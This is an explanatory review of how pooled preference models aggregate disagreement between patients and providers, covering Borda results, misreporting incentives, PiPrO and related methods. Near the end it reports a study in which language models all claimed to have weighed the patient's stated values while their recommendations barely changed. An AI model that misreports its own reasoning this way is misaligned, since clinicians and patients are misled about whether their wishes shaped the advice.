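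Halpern and colleagues report bounds on how much pooling can reduce average utility. Suppose everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and people answer according to a Bradley–Terry model in which a number η multiplies the difference in utility. The larger η is, the more reliably people pick the option they like better. When η is large, the best option's average utility can be about η times that of the pooled model's choice. The ratio may be even higher, but only up to a limit proportional to η². With one comparison per person, even the best possible method falls short by a factor of about η/2 in some cases. These are worst cases, and typical losses may be far smaller.

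Whether strong preferences should count for more is a separate question. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. In medicine, a rule that gave more weight to strong preferences would also give more weight to anyone who exaggerated.

### When pooling gets the average right

Pooling does sometimes recover the order of the options by average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues' Theorem 3.2 gives conditions that guarantee this. A person's deviation for an option is the difference between their utility and the option's average utility. These deviations must follow the same distribution for every option, and a person's deviation for one option must be independent of their deviation for any other. Even a small advantage in average utility must also make an option win more than half the time, which is true when the deviations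 are normally or uniformly distributed.

Inattention, passing moods and accidental clicks come close to meeting this condition. They are about as likely to affect one option as another, and with enough data they cancel out. If patients and providers wanted the same things and their answers differed only through carelessness, pooling their answers would be sensible, and the larger sample would make the estimates more precise.

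Disagreement between groups usually violates the condition. A patient who dislikes one injection more than average will probably dislike the next one more than average too, so the deviations are not independent. Their distribution also differs between options. The two groups in the cholesterol study are further apart on a strong injection than on a weak tablet, because they disagree about needles and large reductions in LDL.

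Pooling can still give the right answer when the condition is broken, because the theorem shows only that the condition is sufficient. In the tablet-and-injection example, pooling does almost as well as averaging. If we put the two groups' utilities on one scale, which is questionable, the average utility favours the tablet once patients exceed about 64 per cent of the sample, compared with 63 per cent for the pooled model. The two thresholds are close because the differences in utility are small, and for small differences the chance of choosing an option rises almost in proportion to its advantage in utility.

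Pooling is even safer for choosing the top-ranked drug when both groups have the same favourite. If we add a daily tablet that lowers LDL by 60 per cent, with the same risks and cost as before, then on the mean weights 64 per cent of patients and 52 per cent of physicians would choose it over the injection. Against the weaker tablet, 54 per cent of patients and 68 per cent of physicians would choose it. It has the highest Borda count in each group, and therefore in any mixture of the two. The groups still disagree about which drug should come second, but that matters only to people who cannot take the first.

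### Why it can pay to misreport

People can sometimes get a better result under Borda by misstating their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. In the example with 55 patients and 45 providers, B wins if everyone answers honestly. If the patients pretend to prefer C to B and report A, C, B, the score for B falls to 0.45, C rises to 0.50, and A wins with 0.55. A still wins if only 36 of the 55 patients do this.

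A is the providers' last choice, so they have reason to respond by reporting C, B, A. C then scores 0.725 and wins, even though every patient and provider actually prefers B to C.

Keeping people's preferences separate does not remove the incentive to misreport them. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) examined two methods designed for people with diverse preferences and found that both reward misreporting. With one of them, a single person can, in the worst case, make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

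Any method that entirely removes the incentive to be dishonest may achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average utility, where k is the number of people. The reason is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about voting, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed person or consider only two fixed options. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that takes the median of people's estimated weights, so that exaggerating has little effect. It comes close to removing the incentive, but only under extra assumptions about the available options and the data.

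This may not matter much for a survey about cholesterol drugs. One respondent among a thousand has almost no influence, and few would know how the analyst would combine the answers. Organised groups are a more realistic concern. A patients' association or a drug company that knew its survey would be used to build a recommender might coach respondents, although it would be easier to recruit more people who already agree with it. In the tablet-and-injection example, adding about 90 patients who answered truthfully was enough to change the result.

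### A voting rule nobody chose

Researchers now treat the Borda result as established in preference learning and argue mainly about what to do with it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) surveys work on voting rules and similar procedures that computers learn from data. An and Du use the term "accidental Borda". Their concern is that developers are already using a voting rule, often without meaning to, though Borda itself may not be a bad one. They would prefer developers to decide first what the rule should do, such as respect strong majorities, protect minorities or resist manipulation, and then design the training to match. Arrow's theorem on voting rules shows that not every such aim can be met at once.

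An and Du also cite a warning from the researchers Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig against borrowing too freely from the theory of elections. An election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot can produce endless different answers and changes as developers collect more data. This warning applies less to a treatment recommender. It chooses among a handful of approved drugs and learns from a survey that researchers run once, which is much more like an election, so the results about voting carry over fairly directly, apart from the complications that attribute weights introduce.

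## Why can a pooled model not explain disagreement?

Suppose 100 patients and 100 providers each choose once between drug A and drug B, and each drug is chosen 100 times. This could happen because everyone is indifferent and picks at random, or because every patient chooses A and every provider chooses B. In both cases, the pooled model estimates no difference in utility between the drugs and a 50 per cent chance of choosing each.

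A hospital choosing between two drugs would want to know whether everyone is indifferent or the groups want opposite things. If everyone is indifferent, it can buy the cheaper drug without making anyone worse off, but if the groups want opposite things, a whole group has rejected that drug. The pooled model can only treat this conflict as part of the random component of utility, which also includes careless answers. This is the clearest example of Templin and colleagues' second criticism, that a pooled model cannot explain disagreement or identify where it is greatest.

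### What anonymous answers leave open

A 50–50 result can also have a third cause, as Saravanan, Salla and Kota point out in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026). Some respondents may have wanted to answer "no preference" or "I can't compare these", but the survey made them choose. The paper describes the answers to a question with three numbers:

- μ is the average answer, counting A as +1 and B as −1.
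- τ is the lasting disagreement, meaning the variance between people in their own average answers.
- α is the share of answers that would have been "neither" if the survey had allowed it.

Theorem 3.1 in the paper says that anonymous forced choices determine μ exactly but leave τ and α free within these limits:

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

When the answers split evenly, μ is 0 and τ can be anything from 0 to 1. In the first toy example, 55 per cent of answers favoured the tablet, so μ is 0.1. τ could be 0, if everyone leans slightly towards the tablet, or as high as 0.99, if 55 per cent of people would always choose it and the rest never would. The range of τ is smaller when the answers are more lopsided. If 90 per cent favour the tablet, τ cannot exceed 0.36.

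A larger survey would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the analyst knows the exact share choosing each drug. Saravanan and colleagues add that if two populations have the same μ, no test on such answers can tell them apart better than chance.

Asking about more pairs of drugs sometimes gives a hint. For any three options, the Bradley–Terry model implies that

P(A over B) × P(B over C) × P(C over A) = P(A over C) × P(C over B) × P(B over A)

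*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) uses this equation to show that a mixture of two groups need not follow the model even when each group does. In the earlier example of 55 patients and 45 providers ranking three drugs, the left side is 0.55 × 1 × 0.45, or about 0.25, and the right side is zero, so no single Bradley–Terry model fits. But people who all want the same thing could also violate the equation if they do not choose in the way the model assumes.

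Passing the check proves little, because a pooled dataset can look like indifference on every question even when the respondents have strong views. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) describes a case in which half the respondents have one set of attribute weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights. Every pair of options then splits 50–50, however many pairs the survey includes. Patients and providers are not that far apart. In the cholesterol study, both groups preferred tablets and larger reductions in LDL.

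### Two impossibility results

Siththaranjan and colleagues consider methods that learn from comparisons, each recording two options and which one a randomly drawn person preferred. They prove (Theorem 3.4) that any method that always gives the same output for the same data will fail to rank options by average utility for some population, even with unlimited comparisons.

The proof uses the two populations from the previous section. Choices split 50–50 in both, but one population favours the new drug on average and the other favours the old one. The method must return the same ranking for both, so the ranking is wrong for at least one of them.

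This proof assumes that people always choose the option they like better. Real answers are noisier, but the noise does not carry enough information about how strong people's preferences are. Shirali and colleagues credit Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang with extending the theorem to Bradley–Terry choices, and prove a more general version as Proposition 5.1. It shows that no method can learn the ranking by average utility without some information about the respondents, whenever there are at least two options and two types of people and the chance of choosing an option varies continuously with the difference in utility. Learning the ranking here means only beating guessing by some fixed margin, using a sample whose size can depend on the average utilities but not on how people's preferences spread around them.

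One of their three proofs works by diluting a strong preference among indifferent people. Suppose everyone favours the tablet by one unit of utility, so that 73 per cent of answers go to the tablet. Suppose instead that one person in 100 favours it by 100 units and the other 99 are indifferent. The average is still one unit, but the tablet's share drops to 50.5 per cent. If one person in a million favours it by a million units, the answers are almost indistinguishable from coin tosses. The same construction works for a population that favours the injection on average, and no method can return both rankings from the same answers.

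The problem shown by this proof also arises with moderate preferences. This matters to survey analysts because nobody cares a million times more than average about a cholesterol drug. Suppose patients make up 60 per cent of a sample and choose the tablet 90 per cent of the time, while providers choose it only 2 per cent of the time. The tablet's pooled share is 54.8 per cent. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the tablet's utility minus the injection's is 2.20 for patients and −3.89 for providers, so average utility favours the injection by 0.24. The pooled share would be the same if everyone chose the tablet 54.8 per cent of the time, but average utility would then favour the tablet by 0.19.

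Average utility may not be the right goal, and someone who rejects it could dismiss both results. Proposition 5.2 in the same paper is harder to dismiss because it concerns disagreement itself. It covers M-estimators, which include most practical methods and choose the estimate that minimises a total penalty over the data. No M-estimator can reliably estimate from anonymous data how much a difference in utility varies between types of people. In a large dataset, the total penalty depends on the population only through the overall share of people choosing each option, and populations with very different amounts of disagreement can have the same shares.

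### How little extra information is enough

An analyst can detect lasting disagreement without knowing anyone's name or role. It is enough to know that two answers came from the same person. Saravanan and colleagues show that

τ = 2 × (how often two different people disagree − how often one person, asked twice, disagrees with themselves)

In the opening example, two randomly chosen people disagree half the time, whether everyone is indifferent or patients always choose A and providers always choose B. In the first case, one person asked twice also gives different answers half the time, so τ is 0. In the second, nobody changes their answer, so τ is 1.

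The formula assumes that a person's second answer does not depend on the first. Someone who remembers the first answer may just repeat it, which would make indifference look like a firm preference. Repeating a question also cannot identify people who wanted to answer "neither", so the survey has to offer that option. The cholesterol study let respondents refuse both drugs, but a person can refuse both and still dislike one more. In the paper's simulations, an analyst needed both repeated questions and a "neither" option to distinguish noise, lasting disagreement and forced answers, but there are no tests on real respondents.

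Shirali and colleagues use linked answers to estimate roughly how much people differ, and correct the training accordingly. In a small simulation with three types of people, ordinary training favoured a compromise between the types, although other options had higher average utility. The correction moved the result towards those options.

A larger test used a language model and three simulated types of reader, who liked long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the readers' average preference in 89.6 per cent of test cases. With labels from all three types for every pair, agreement rose to 93.9 per cent. For a chatbot trained directly on the choices, it rose from 67.4 to 71.7 per cent. The gains are modest, and the improved method learns only from answers on which all three types agree, so it matches the average more closely but does not describe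 how the readers disagree.

Estimating average utility takes more repetition than detecting disagreement. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, prove that the number of times each person may have to answer the same question grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between any two options. Halving the gap therefore adds a fixed number of repeats, whereas with a more naive method it quadruples the number. Both results assume that the analyst knows how noisy people's answers are. Repeats can be hard to get. One chatbot dataset they cite has 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average.

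Another way to detect disagreement is to offer three options at a time. Imagine three drugs that differ only in one disputed attribute, with a low, medium and high level. Half the respondents give this attribute a weight of 3 per level and the other half −3. Respondents split 50–50 on every pair. But when they choose from all three, only about 5 per cent pick the middle drug, compared with a third if everyone were indifferent. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that one such choice per person can reveal the whole distribution of preferences, given enough people. The theorem requires that utility is a weighted sum of attributes, that the attributes vary enough, and that people's preferences are unrelated to which options they saw.

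Their simulation included two personality types with exactly opposite tastes and a third type. A method that used two-way choices to sort respondents into types predicted the opposed types' preferences with 51.5 and 55.0 per cent accuracy, barely better than chance. Three-way choices raised accuracy to 58.4 per cent for both. A model trained on more data, with each respondent's true type recorded, reached 76.0 and 77.3 per cent.

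Each respondent in a choice experiment answers several questions, so the data already link answers from the same person. A developer who deletes the respondent numbers before training loses evidence of disagreement that took no extra work to collect. Even with those numbers, the developer could not tell whether the people on one side of the disagreement were patients.

### Giving each option a spread of utilities

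Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, a way to look for hidden disagreement when even the respondent numbers are missing. An ordinary model gives each option a single utility, while theirs gives it a range of utilities, meant to cover those it would get from different people or under different criteria. One version describes the range with a mean μ̂ and a standard deviation σ̂. Another spreads probability over ten fixed values.

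Training adjusts these numbers to make the observed choices as likely as possible. In the version with a mean and a standard deviation, each choice of a over b adds this loss:

−log Φ( [μ̂(a) − μ̂(b)] / √[σ̂(a)² + σ̂(b)²] )

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. If a's mean is one unit higher than b's and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 92 per cent of people will choose a. If both are 2, the prediction drops to 64 per cent. The model gives an option a large standard deviation when its results against other options are closer to even than you would expect from its mean.

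In the simulation described earlier, the model gave wide spreads to the options that divided people, as it should.

However, the method cannot distinguish indifference from conflict in the opening example, which has only two drugs. If A and B have the same mean, the top of the fraction is zero, and the prediction is 50 per cent whatever the spreads are. The method can find disagreement only by comparing many options, and only if its assumptions about the shape of the spreads are roughly right. It assumes, for example, that a person's deviations from the mean are independent between options, which is false for anyone who dislikes all injections.

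To measure how much hidden context affects a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues use a version of r², the share of variation that a statistical model explains:

r² = variance of the options' means / (variance of the options' means + average variance within an option)

A value of 1 for the measure would mean that each option has the same utility for everyone. The researchers tested the measure on comparisons of chatbot answers. Raters had judged half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. In the original data, a model could often guess the criterion from the user's request, so the researchers had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion.

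| Training data | r², mean and standard deviation | r², ten fixed values |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Combining the two criteria lowered r² in both versions, so the measure responds to hidden context. Its value is hard to interpret alone, because 0.53 came from the combined data in one version and from harmlessness alone in the other. A developer with one dataset and one value of r² would not know whether it was low or what divided the raters. The researchers knew two criteria were involved because they had built the dataset that way.

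The method is weaker on disagreements between real people. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models could identify which pairs of chatbot answers divided people, using two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. They scored each model by how often it rated a divided pair as more contentious than one people agreed on, so guessing would score 0.5. The Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Distributional preference learning, with the loss above, scored 0.55 and 0.57 on the two datasets, but was much less accurate at predicting which answer people preferred.

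A modified version by Zhang, Wang and colleagues did better, scoring 0.62 and 0.58, and predicted preferences about as accurately as the ordinary models. It allowed for correlation between a person's opinions of the two answers, and was also trained on ties and on how strongly people preferred one answer. Much of the improvement may therefore come from richer data.

### What group labels add

If the dataset records who is a patient and who is a provider, the analyst can ask directly where the groups differ. Simply adding a "patient" term to the utility formula would achieve nothing. The term would raise or lower both options by the same amount, and only differences in utility affect the choice. The label has to interact with the attributes:

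utility = (w₁ + d₁ × patient) × attribute 1 + (w₂ + d₂ × patient) × attribute 2 + … + a random part

"Patient" is 1 for patients and 0 for providers. The weights w belong to providers, and each interaction term d is the amount by which the patients' weight differs. An interaction term near zero suggests agreement about that attribute. The cholesterol study fitted the groups separately, but subtracting its weights shows what the terms would look like:

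| Change in the drug | Physicians' weight (w) | Interaction term (d) | Patients' weight divided by physicians' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection instead of tablet | −0.26 | −1.07 | 5.1 |
| Every two weeks instead of daily | 0.19 | +0.57 | 4.0 |
| LDL reduction of 35% instead of 10% | 0.39 | +0.43 | 2.1 |
| LDL reduction of 60% instead of 10% | 1.14 | −0.14 | 0.9 |

On these figures the dispute is mostly about needles and timing.

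The same weights can also show which decisions divide the groups most. For each pair of drugs, the analyst predicts how many patients and how many physicians would choose the first, and takes the difference. Here are the three pairs from the previous section, with the risks and cost equal:

| Choice | Patients | Physicians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortnightly injection (60% reduction) over daily tablet (35%) | 40% | 66% | 26 points |
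| Daily tablet (60%) over daily tablet (35%) | 54% | 68% | 14 points |
| Daily tablet (60%) over fortnightly injection (60%) | 64% | 52% | 12 points |

The first pair is the only one in which most patients and most physicians want different drugs. A clinic could use scores like these to decide which prescriptions need a longer conversation. If the survey had also varied the patient's circumstances, such as a previous heart attack, the scores could show which patients' treatment is most contentious. Templin and colleagues find that pooled models lack this information, and obtaining it takes one extra column in the dataset.

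### Different preferences or different amounts of error?

The interaction term for a 60 per cent reduction in LDL is close to zero, so patients and physicians gave it similar weights, of about 1. Yet LDL had the largest gap in relative importance of any attribute, at 14 per cent for patients and 33 per cent for physicians, because the patients' weights are larger overall. The differences between each attribute's best and worst levels add up to about 6.9 units for patients and 3.4 for physicians, so a similar LDL weight is a much smaller share of the patients' total.

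The overall size of the weights in a choice model is ambiguous because the model fixes the amount of random error at a standard value and measures every weight against it. A group that answers consistently gets larger weights than one that answers erratically, even if both want the same things. If the providers' weights were all double the patients', every interaction term would differ from zero, and an analyst might report disagreement about every attribute when the only difference was that providers answered more consistently.

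In 1993 the choice researchers Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test that separates the two explanations. It has two steps.

1. Fit one model to the patients and another to the providers. Then fit a joint model in which both groups have the same weights, except that a single scale factor multiplies all of one group's weights. The joint model always fits at least slightly worse, because it has fewer numbers to adjust. The test statistic is −2 × [LL(joint) − LL(patients) − LL(providers)], where LL is the log-likelihood, a measure of how well a model fits. If the statistic is larger than chance would explain, the groups have different preferences.
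2. If the joint model fits well enough, compare it with a version in which the scale factor is fixed at 1. If that version fits clearly worse, the groups share the same preferences but differ in how much random error their answers contain.

When the first step shows that patients and providers have different preferences, the test stops there, because it can compare their amounts of error only if they share the same weights.

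The ratios in the last column of the table of weights give a rough version of the first step. If patients and physicians differed only in random error, the ratios would all be about the same. They range from 0.9 to 5.1, so no single scale factor can reconcile the groups. Unlike the real test, this comparison ignores margins of error, but the range is wide.

The German HIV study is closer to the other pattern. Mühlbacher and colleagues report a weight of 0.85 for life expectancy among physicians and 0.74 among patients, although life expectancy made up a slightly smaller share of the physicians' total. The physicians' weights add up to about 1.4 times the patients', but the shares are nearly the same. One would expect roughly this result if the two groups had similar relative weights and the physicians answered with less random error. The physicians were predicting what patients would choose,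 so they may all have had a similar typical patient in mind, whereas the patients answered for themselves.

"Random error" in this test also includes disagreement within a group. If half the patients loved injections and half hated them, the average weight would be near zero, and the patients would look indifferent. As in the pooled model, the average would hide the disagreement, and separating patients from providers would not reveal it. Latent class models can help because they group people by their pattern of choices.

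### What labels cannot supply

An interaction term describes a difference without giving the reason for it. Physicians in the cholesterol study gave more weight to large reductions in LDL than patients did. Patients may not know how much high LDL raises the risk of a heart attack, as the study's researchers suspect. Or they may know and still prefer to avoid needles. Or physicians may have treatment targets to meet. Any of these could produce the same weights, but better information would change patients' choices only in the first case.

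Some of the difference between patients and physicians in that study could also be due to age or income. More than nine in ten of the physicians were 40 or younger, and they probably earned more than most of the patients. An analyst can check this only if the survey recorded age and income and the two groups overlap on both.

Finding the reasons requires asking people. A survey can invite respondents to explain a few of their choices in their own words, and interviewers can follow up with the people whose answers differ most from the other group's. A patient might write, "I travel for work and can't keep an injection cold." No weight for "injection" includes that reason, and knowing it may suggest a practical solution.

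When nobody asks raters why they chose an answer, researchers have to guess from the cases why they disagreed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues read 200 disputed pairs of chatbot answers and drew up a list of ten causes. Three of the researchers then sorted another 100 pairs. The most common cause was length, which played a part in 38 per cent of disputed pairs in one dataset and 44 per cent in the other. The three researchers agreed with each other only moderately, and the raters had not given their reasons. People do not always know why they prefer something, so stated reasons can be unreliable too, but a clinic can at least check them with the patient.

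## Can a model change how much patients and providers count from case to case?

The third criticism from Templin and colleagues is that a pooled model cannot adjust its recommendations to whose priorities matter more in a given context. To test this, we need a formula in which each group can count for more or less. Let x stand for the case, meaning everything the program knows about the patient and the decision. Let w(x) be a mixing weight, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much patients count in that case. Then

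score of an option = w(x) × patients' utility + (1 − w(x)) × providers' utility

The tablet and the injection from the cholesterol study show what the weight does:

| Patients' weight | Tablet's score | Injection's score | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.75 | Injection |
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.56 | Tablet |

The recommendation changes at a weight of about 0.64. A clinic might choose 0.5 for people who have already had a heart attack and 0.8 for people who have already given up on one injectable drug. It would then recommend different drugs to the two groups, even if nobody's utilities differed between them. (As before, putting patients' and physicians' utilities on one scale is questionable.)

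A pooled model has no w to set. It has only one utility for each option, so there is nothing to reweight.

### Weights that depend on who answered

A pooled model can still recommend different drugs in different cases if the dataset describes the cases. Suppose it records whether each question was about someone with a previous heart attack. Suppose also that this makes no difference to what either group prefers, but that physicians answered most of the questions about heart attack patients and patients answered most of the others:

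| Type of case | Answers from patients | Answers from physicians | Share choosing the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous heart attack | 50 | 150 | 60% |
| No heart attack | 150 | 50 | 47% |

The pooled model recommends the injection after a heart attack and the tablet otherwise, because physicians answered more of the questions about heart attack cases. A user might wrongly infer that the developers had decided to give physicians more say in serious cases. If an association of heart attack survivors had recruited the respondents, the recommendations could have been the other way round.

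With two options and a flexible enough model, the predicted share choosing an option in case x is

s(x) × patients' share + (1 − s(x)) × providers' share

where s(x) is the fraction of answers about similar cases that came from patients. So s(x) does the job of w(x), except that it averages the groups' choices instead of their utilities. What counts as a similar case depends on the model. A simple model may carry the mix of respondents in one kind of case over to quite different ones.

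Sometimes a recommendation changes for a better reason, which is that preferences differ between cases. People who have had a heart attack may care more about LDL than other patients do, and a pooled model can reflect that. But pooled data alone can't show whether preferences changed between cases or only the mix of respondents did. A developer who knew which answers came from patients could choose their weight deliberately, for example by counting them twice in some cases and once in others, but this is impossible without group labels.

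*PAFO* (2026) describes the same effect in reward models. When one group supplies most of the training data, a model trained on all of it tends to learn that group's preferences. *PAFO* proposes continuing to train a separate copy of the model on each minority group's answers, which again requires labels.

*EXACT* (2026) proves that when one person's preferences vary by topic, pooling all of that person's answers estimates an average weighted by the number of answers on each topic. For some topics, this average stays wrong however much data there is. Using only answers on similar topics removes the error. For patients and providers, looking up similar cases would solve only part of the problem, because the answers about those cases would still mix the two groups in proportion to how many answers each gave.

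A model can learn weights that vary by case without knowing who is in which group. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trains several reward models at once on unlabelled comparisons of chatbot answers. A separate network uses the user's request to divide a total weight of 1 among the reward models, and the overall prediction is the weighted average of their predictions.

Training finds the weights that best predict the answers in the dataset. The weights therefore estimate which kind of person tends to answer questions like this one, and they too depend on who supplied the data. In a second stage, Shen and colleagues adjust the weights using a few comparisons that come with more context, such as a user's instructions. They multiply each reward model's weight by exp(−loss/τ), where the loss is large if that model predicted the choice badly and τ controls how fast the weights change. They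 then rescale the weights to sum to 1 and train the network to reproduce them.

Suppose one reward model behaves like the patients in the cholesterol study and another like the physicians, each has a weight of 0.5, and τ is 1. A user chooses the tablet. The first model gave that choice a 60 per cent chance and the second 34 per cent, so the first model's weight rises to 0.64. This is a reasonable way to find out whose preferences a user shares, but it does not determine how much a clinic should count the physician's view when the patient disagrees.

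People can also set the weights by hand. In *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency*, a pilot study of antidepressant choice, clinicians moved a slider for each criterion and the program immediately re-ranked the drugs. The sliders weighted criteria, not groups of people, but a slider between patients and providers could work the same way if the program had a separate score from each group.

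### How PiPrO mixes two scores

Templin and colleagues designed PiPrO to make the balance between two groups explicit and adjustable. The groups are physicians and the community, which includes patients. For each case, the language model Llama 3.1 produces two embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a text. One represents the case from the community's point of view and the other from a physician's.

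The same small network, with only two units in its hidden layer, scores both embeddings. The two scores for a case can therefore differ only because the embeddings differ. PiPrO then computes

combined score = α × community score + (1 − α) × physician score

and converts the result into a probability. The mixing weight α (alpha) is learned during training.

The test used 10,000 simulated cases, each with one true outcome, such as whether a patient takes a medication as prescribed. Community feedback was available for every case, but the simulation flipped some of it at random. Physician feedback covered only a random selection of cases at each training step, and it leaned towards optimism because the simulation sometimes recorded "adherence" regardless of the true outcome.

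Training goes as follows:

1. For the first 100 passes through the data, only the network learns, by comparing its predictions with the true outcomes.
2. After that, α changes too. In each pass, the program draws candidate values of α at random from a distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1.
3. The program turns each prediction into a yes or no and checks whether it agrees with the community's feedback and with the physicians'. It combines the two results into a reward, using α as the weight.
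4. The program then favours values of α that earned a higher reward. A mild penalty discourages values far from 0.5.

### What the simulation showed

The mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, fell from about 0.16 to about 0.02 within 150 to 200 passes. The network started untrained, so this fall shows that it learned to predict the simulated outcome, but gives little evidence about whether α helped. The reward rose from about 0.37 to the high 0.8s in the first few dozen passes, before α had started to change, and then rose slowly to about 0.9.

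α did respond to the quality of the feedback. When the community's feedback became noisier, α moved towards the physicians, and when the physicians' became more biased, it moved towards the community. When both were poor, it settled near 0.5.

More surprisingly, α climbed almost to 1 when neither source had noise or bias, which left physicians with hardly any influence. One possible reason is that community feedback covered every case, while physician feedback covered only some.

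The form of the reward may also explain why α so often ends up at an extreme. Suppose the predictions agree with the community's feedback 90 per cent of the time and with the physicians' 85 per cent. If the reward is the weighted average of the two, it equals 0.85 + 0.05α, which is highest when α is 1. Even a small difference in agreement then pushes all the weight to one side, unless the penalty prevents it. When the two rates are equal, the reward is the same for every α, and the penalty pulls α back to the middle.

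Templin and colleagues also tried fixing α at a range of values under four combinations of noise and bias. In all four, the error was lowest when α was roughly 0.4 to 0.6. The learned α went close to 0 or 1 when only one source was poor, so a developer who wanted accurate predictions would have done better to fix α at 0.5 than to learn it. Templin and colleagues acknowledge that the α that produces the most agreement can differ from the one that predicts best.

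A likely explanation is that the simulation corrupts the feedback but not the embeddings. Both embeddings may still help predict the outcome, and averaging two imperfect predictions usually reduces the error. If so, noisy community feedback is a poor reason to ignore the community's description of the case.

None of this shows that PiPrO does better than pooling. The published results give no error for a pooled model trained on the same data. The methods section mentions a baseline in the plots of error, but the results section gives no figures for one, and none of the titles of the four supplementary files mentions one. The article's conclusion claims that PiPrO substantially improves how well recommendations match different groups' perspectives, particularly when preferences diverge. The obvious way to test that claim is to compare PiPrO with a pooled model.

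The description of the model is also inconsistent. The conclusion calls it a "four-head ensemble" and a table mentions a self-attention mechanism, while the methods section describes one small network that produces two scores. Anyone trying to reproduce the work would need to know which description is right.

### One weight and one true answer

α is a single number for the whole dataset. PiPrO would give patients the same weight in choosing a drug after a heart attack as in choosing one for a mild risk. Templin and colleagues criticise pooled models for failing to adjust to context, but in the version they tested, the weight does not adjust either.

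PiPrO keeps the two scores separate until the last step, so a user could see in which cases they differ most. A clinic could also set α by hand, with different values for different kinds of decision. That would be a small change to the program and would address the criticism about context, provided someone was willing to choose the values. Replacing α with a network that takes the case as input, as in *MiCRo*, would make the weight vary automatically. But if the reward were still agreement with feedback, the network would learn whose feedback is easiest to match in each kind of case.

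The more serious problem is that every simulated case has one true outcome, so a community answer that differs from it is treated as noise and a physician's as bias. This makes sense for a factual question, such as whether a patient will take a drug. If physicians are too optimistic about that, a model should trust them less. In the cholesterol study, though, patients who put more weight on avoiding needles were expressing a preference, not making a worse guess about the same fact.

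If we applied the same scheme to the tablet and the injection, and called the injection the true answer, about 60 per cent of patients' answers and 34 per cent of physicians' would count as errors, and α would move towards the physicians. If we called the tablet the true answer, 40 per cent of patients' answers and 66 per cent of physicians' would count as errors, and α would move towards the patients. Most of the dispute would therefore be decided by whoever defined the true answer.

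Even an apparently neutral outcome can favour patients' or providers' preferences. A tablet that patients like may do well if the goal is adherence, while the injection may do well if the goal is lower LDL after a year. Both goals are reasonable, but choosing between them is partly a choice about whose priorities matter.

### What Templin and colleagues plan next

Templin and colleagues list several limitations, mostly about realism. The cases and feedback are synthetic, and real feedback may vary in quality and frequency over time. A yes-or-no answer cannot express a mild or mixed preference. They varied only α and did not systematically explore other design choices, such as the network's structure or learning rate. They also expect that the method may be hard to scale to larger datasets or use in real time.

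They also warn that giving the community more weight could reinforce misinformation or bias already present there. Organised groups could submit false feedback too. They suggest safeguards such as community advisory boards, diverse representation in the data, and checking recommendations against published evidence, but the simulation doesn't test any of them.

The researchers next plan to build a dataset with real communities. They then propose to use PiPrO in a clinic for choices between a drug and a change in lifestyle. Clinicians and patients would review each recommendation and record what they preferred and why. The researchers would track patients' adherence, symptoms, side effects and sense of burden. They also suggest a randomised trial, or a stepped-wedge rollout, in which sites start using the system at different times in random order.

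The recorded reasons could be the most useful part, because preference weights do not include them. A trial could compare PiPrO with a pooled model and with a version that fixes α at 0.5.

### Telling a language model what the patient wants

General-purpose language models have no α, but a physician can tell the model what the patient wants and see whether its advice changes. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested this with four models and two cases, one in oncology and one in cardiology. Both cases came from de-identified notes on patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

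Each case appeared 13 times, once with no stated preference and 12 times with one, such as that quality of life mattered more than length of life or that the patient would accept higher risks for a chance of a better result. With four models, this made 104 trials. The models rated how aggressive their own recommendations were, from 1 (most conservative) to 5.

For eight of the statements, Basu had decided in advance whether the rating should rise or fall:

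| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average shift in points | Shifts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 8 of 8 |

In every trial with a stated preference, every model reported that it had taken the patient's values into account, but these reports are a poor guide to how much the recommendation changed. The choice of model mattered about as much as the patient's wishes did. With no preference stated, GPT-5.2 rated its recommendations 1.5 points more aggressive than Claude or Gemini rated theirs.

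Basu calls the shifts modest, and the paper reports them as 3 to 7 per cent of the largest possible shift. That range appears to be a mistake, because the paper's own index gives 13 to 27 per cent. The index also understates how responsive the models were. It divides each shift by four points, the full length of the scale, but a model that starts at 3 can move only two points in either direction. DeepSeek-R1's average shift was more than half of what was possible.

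There is also no agreed figure for how much a recommendation should change. A patient with chest pain may need much the same tests whatever he thinks about side effects. An unchanged rating counted as a miss in the tally of expected shifts, though leaving it unchanged may sometimes have been right.

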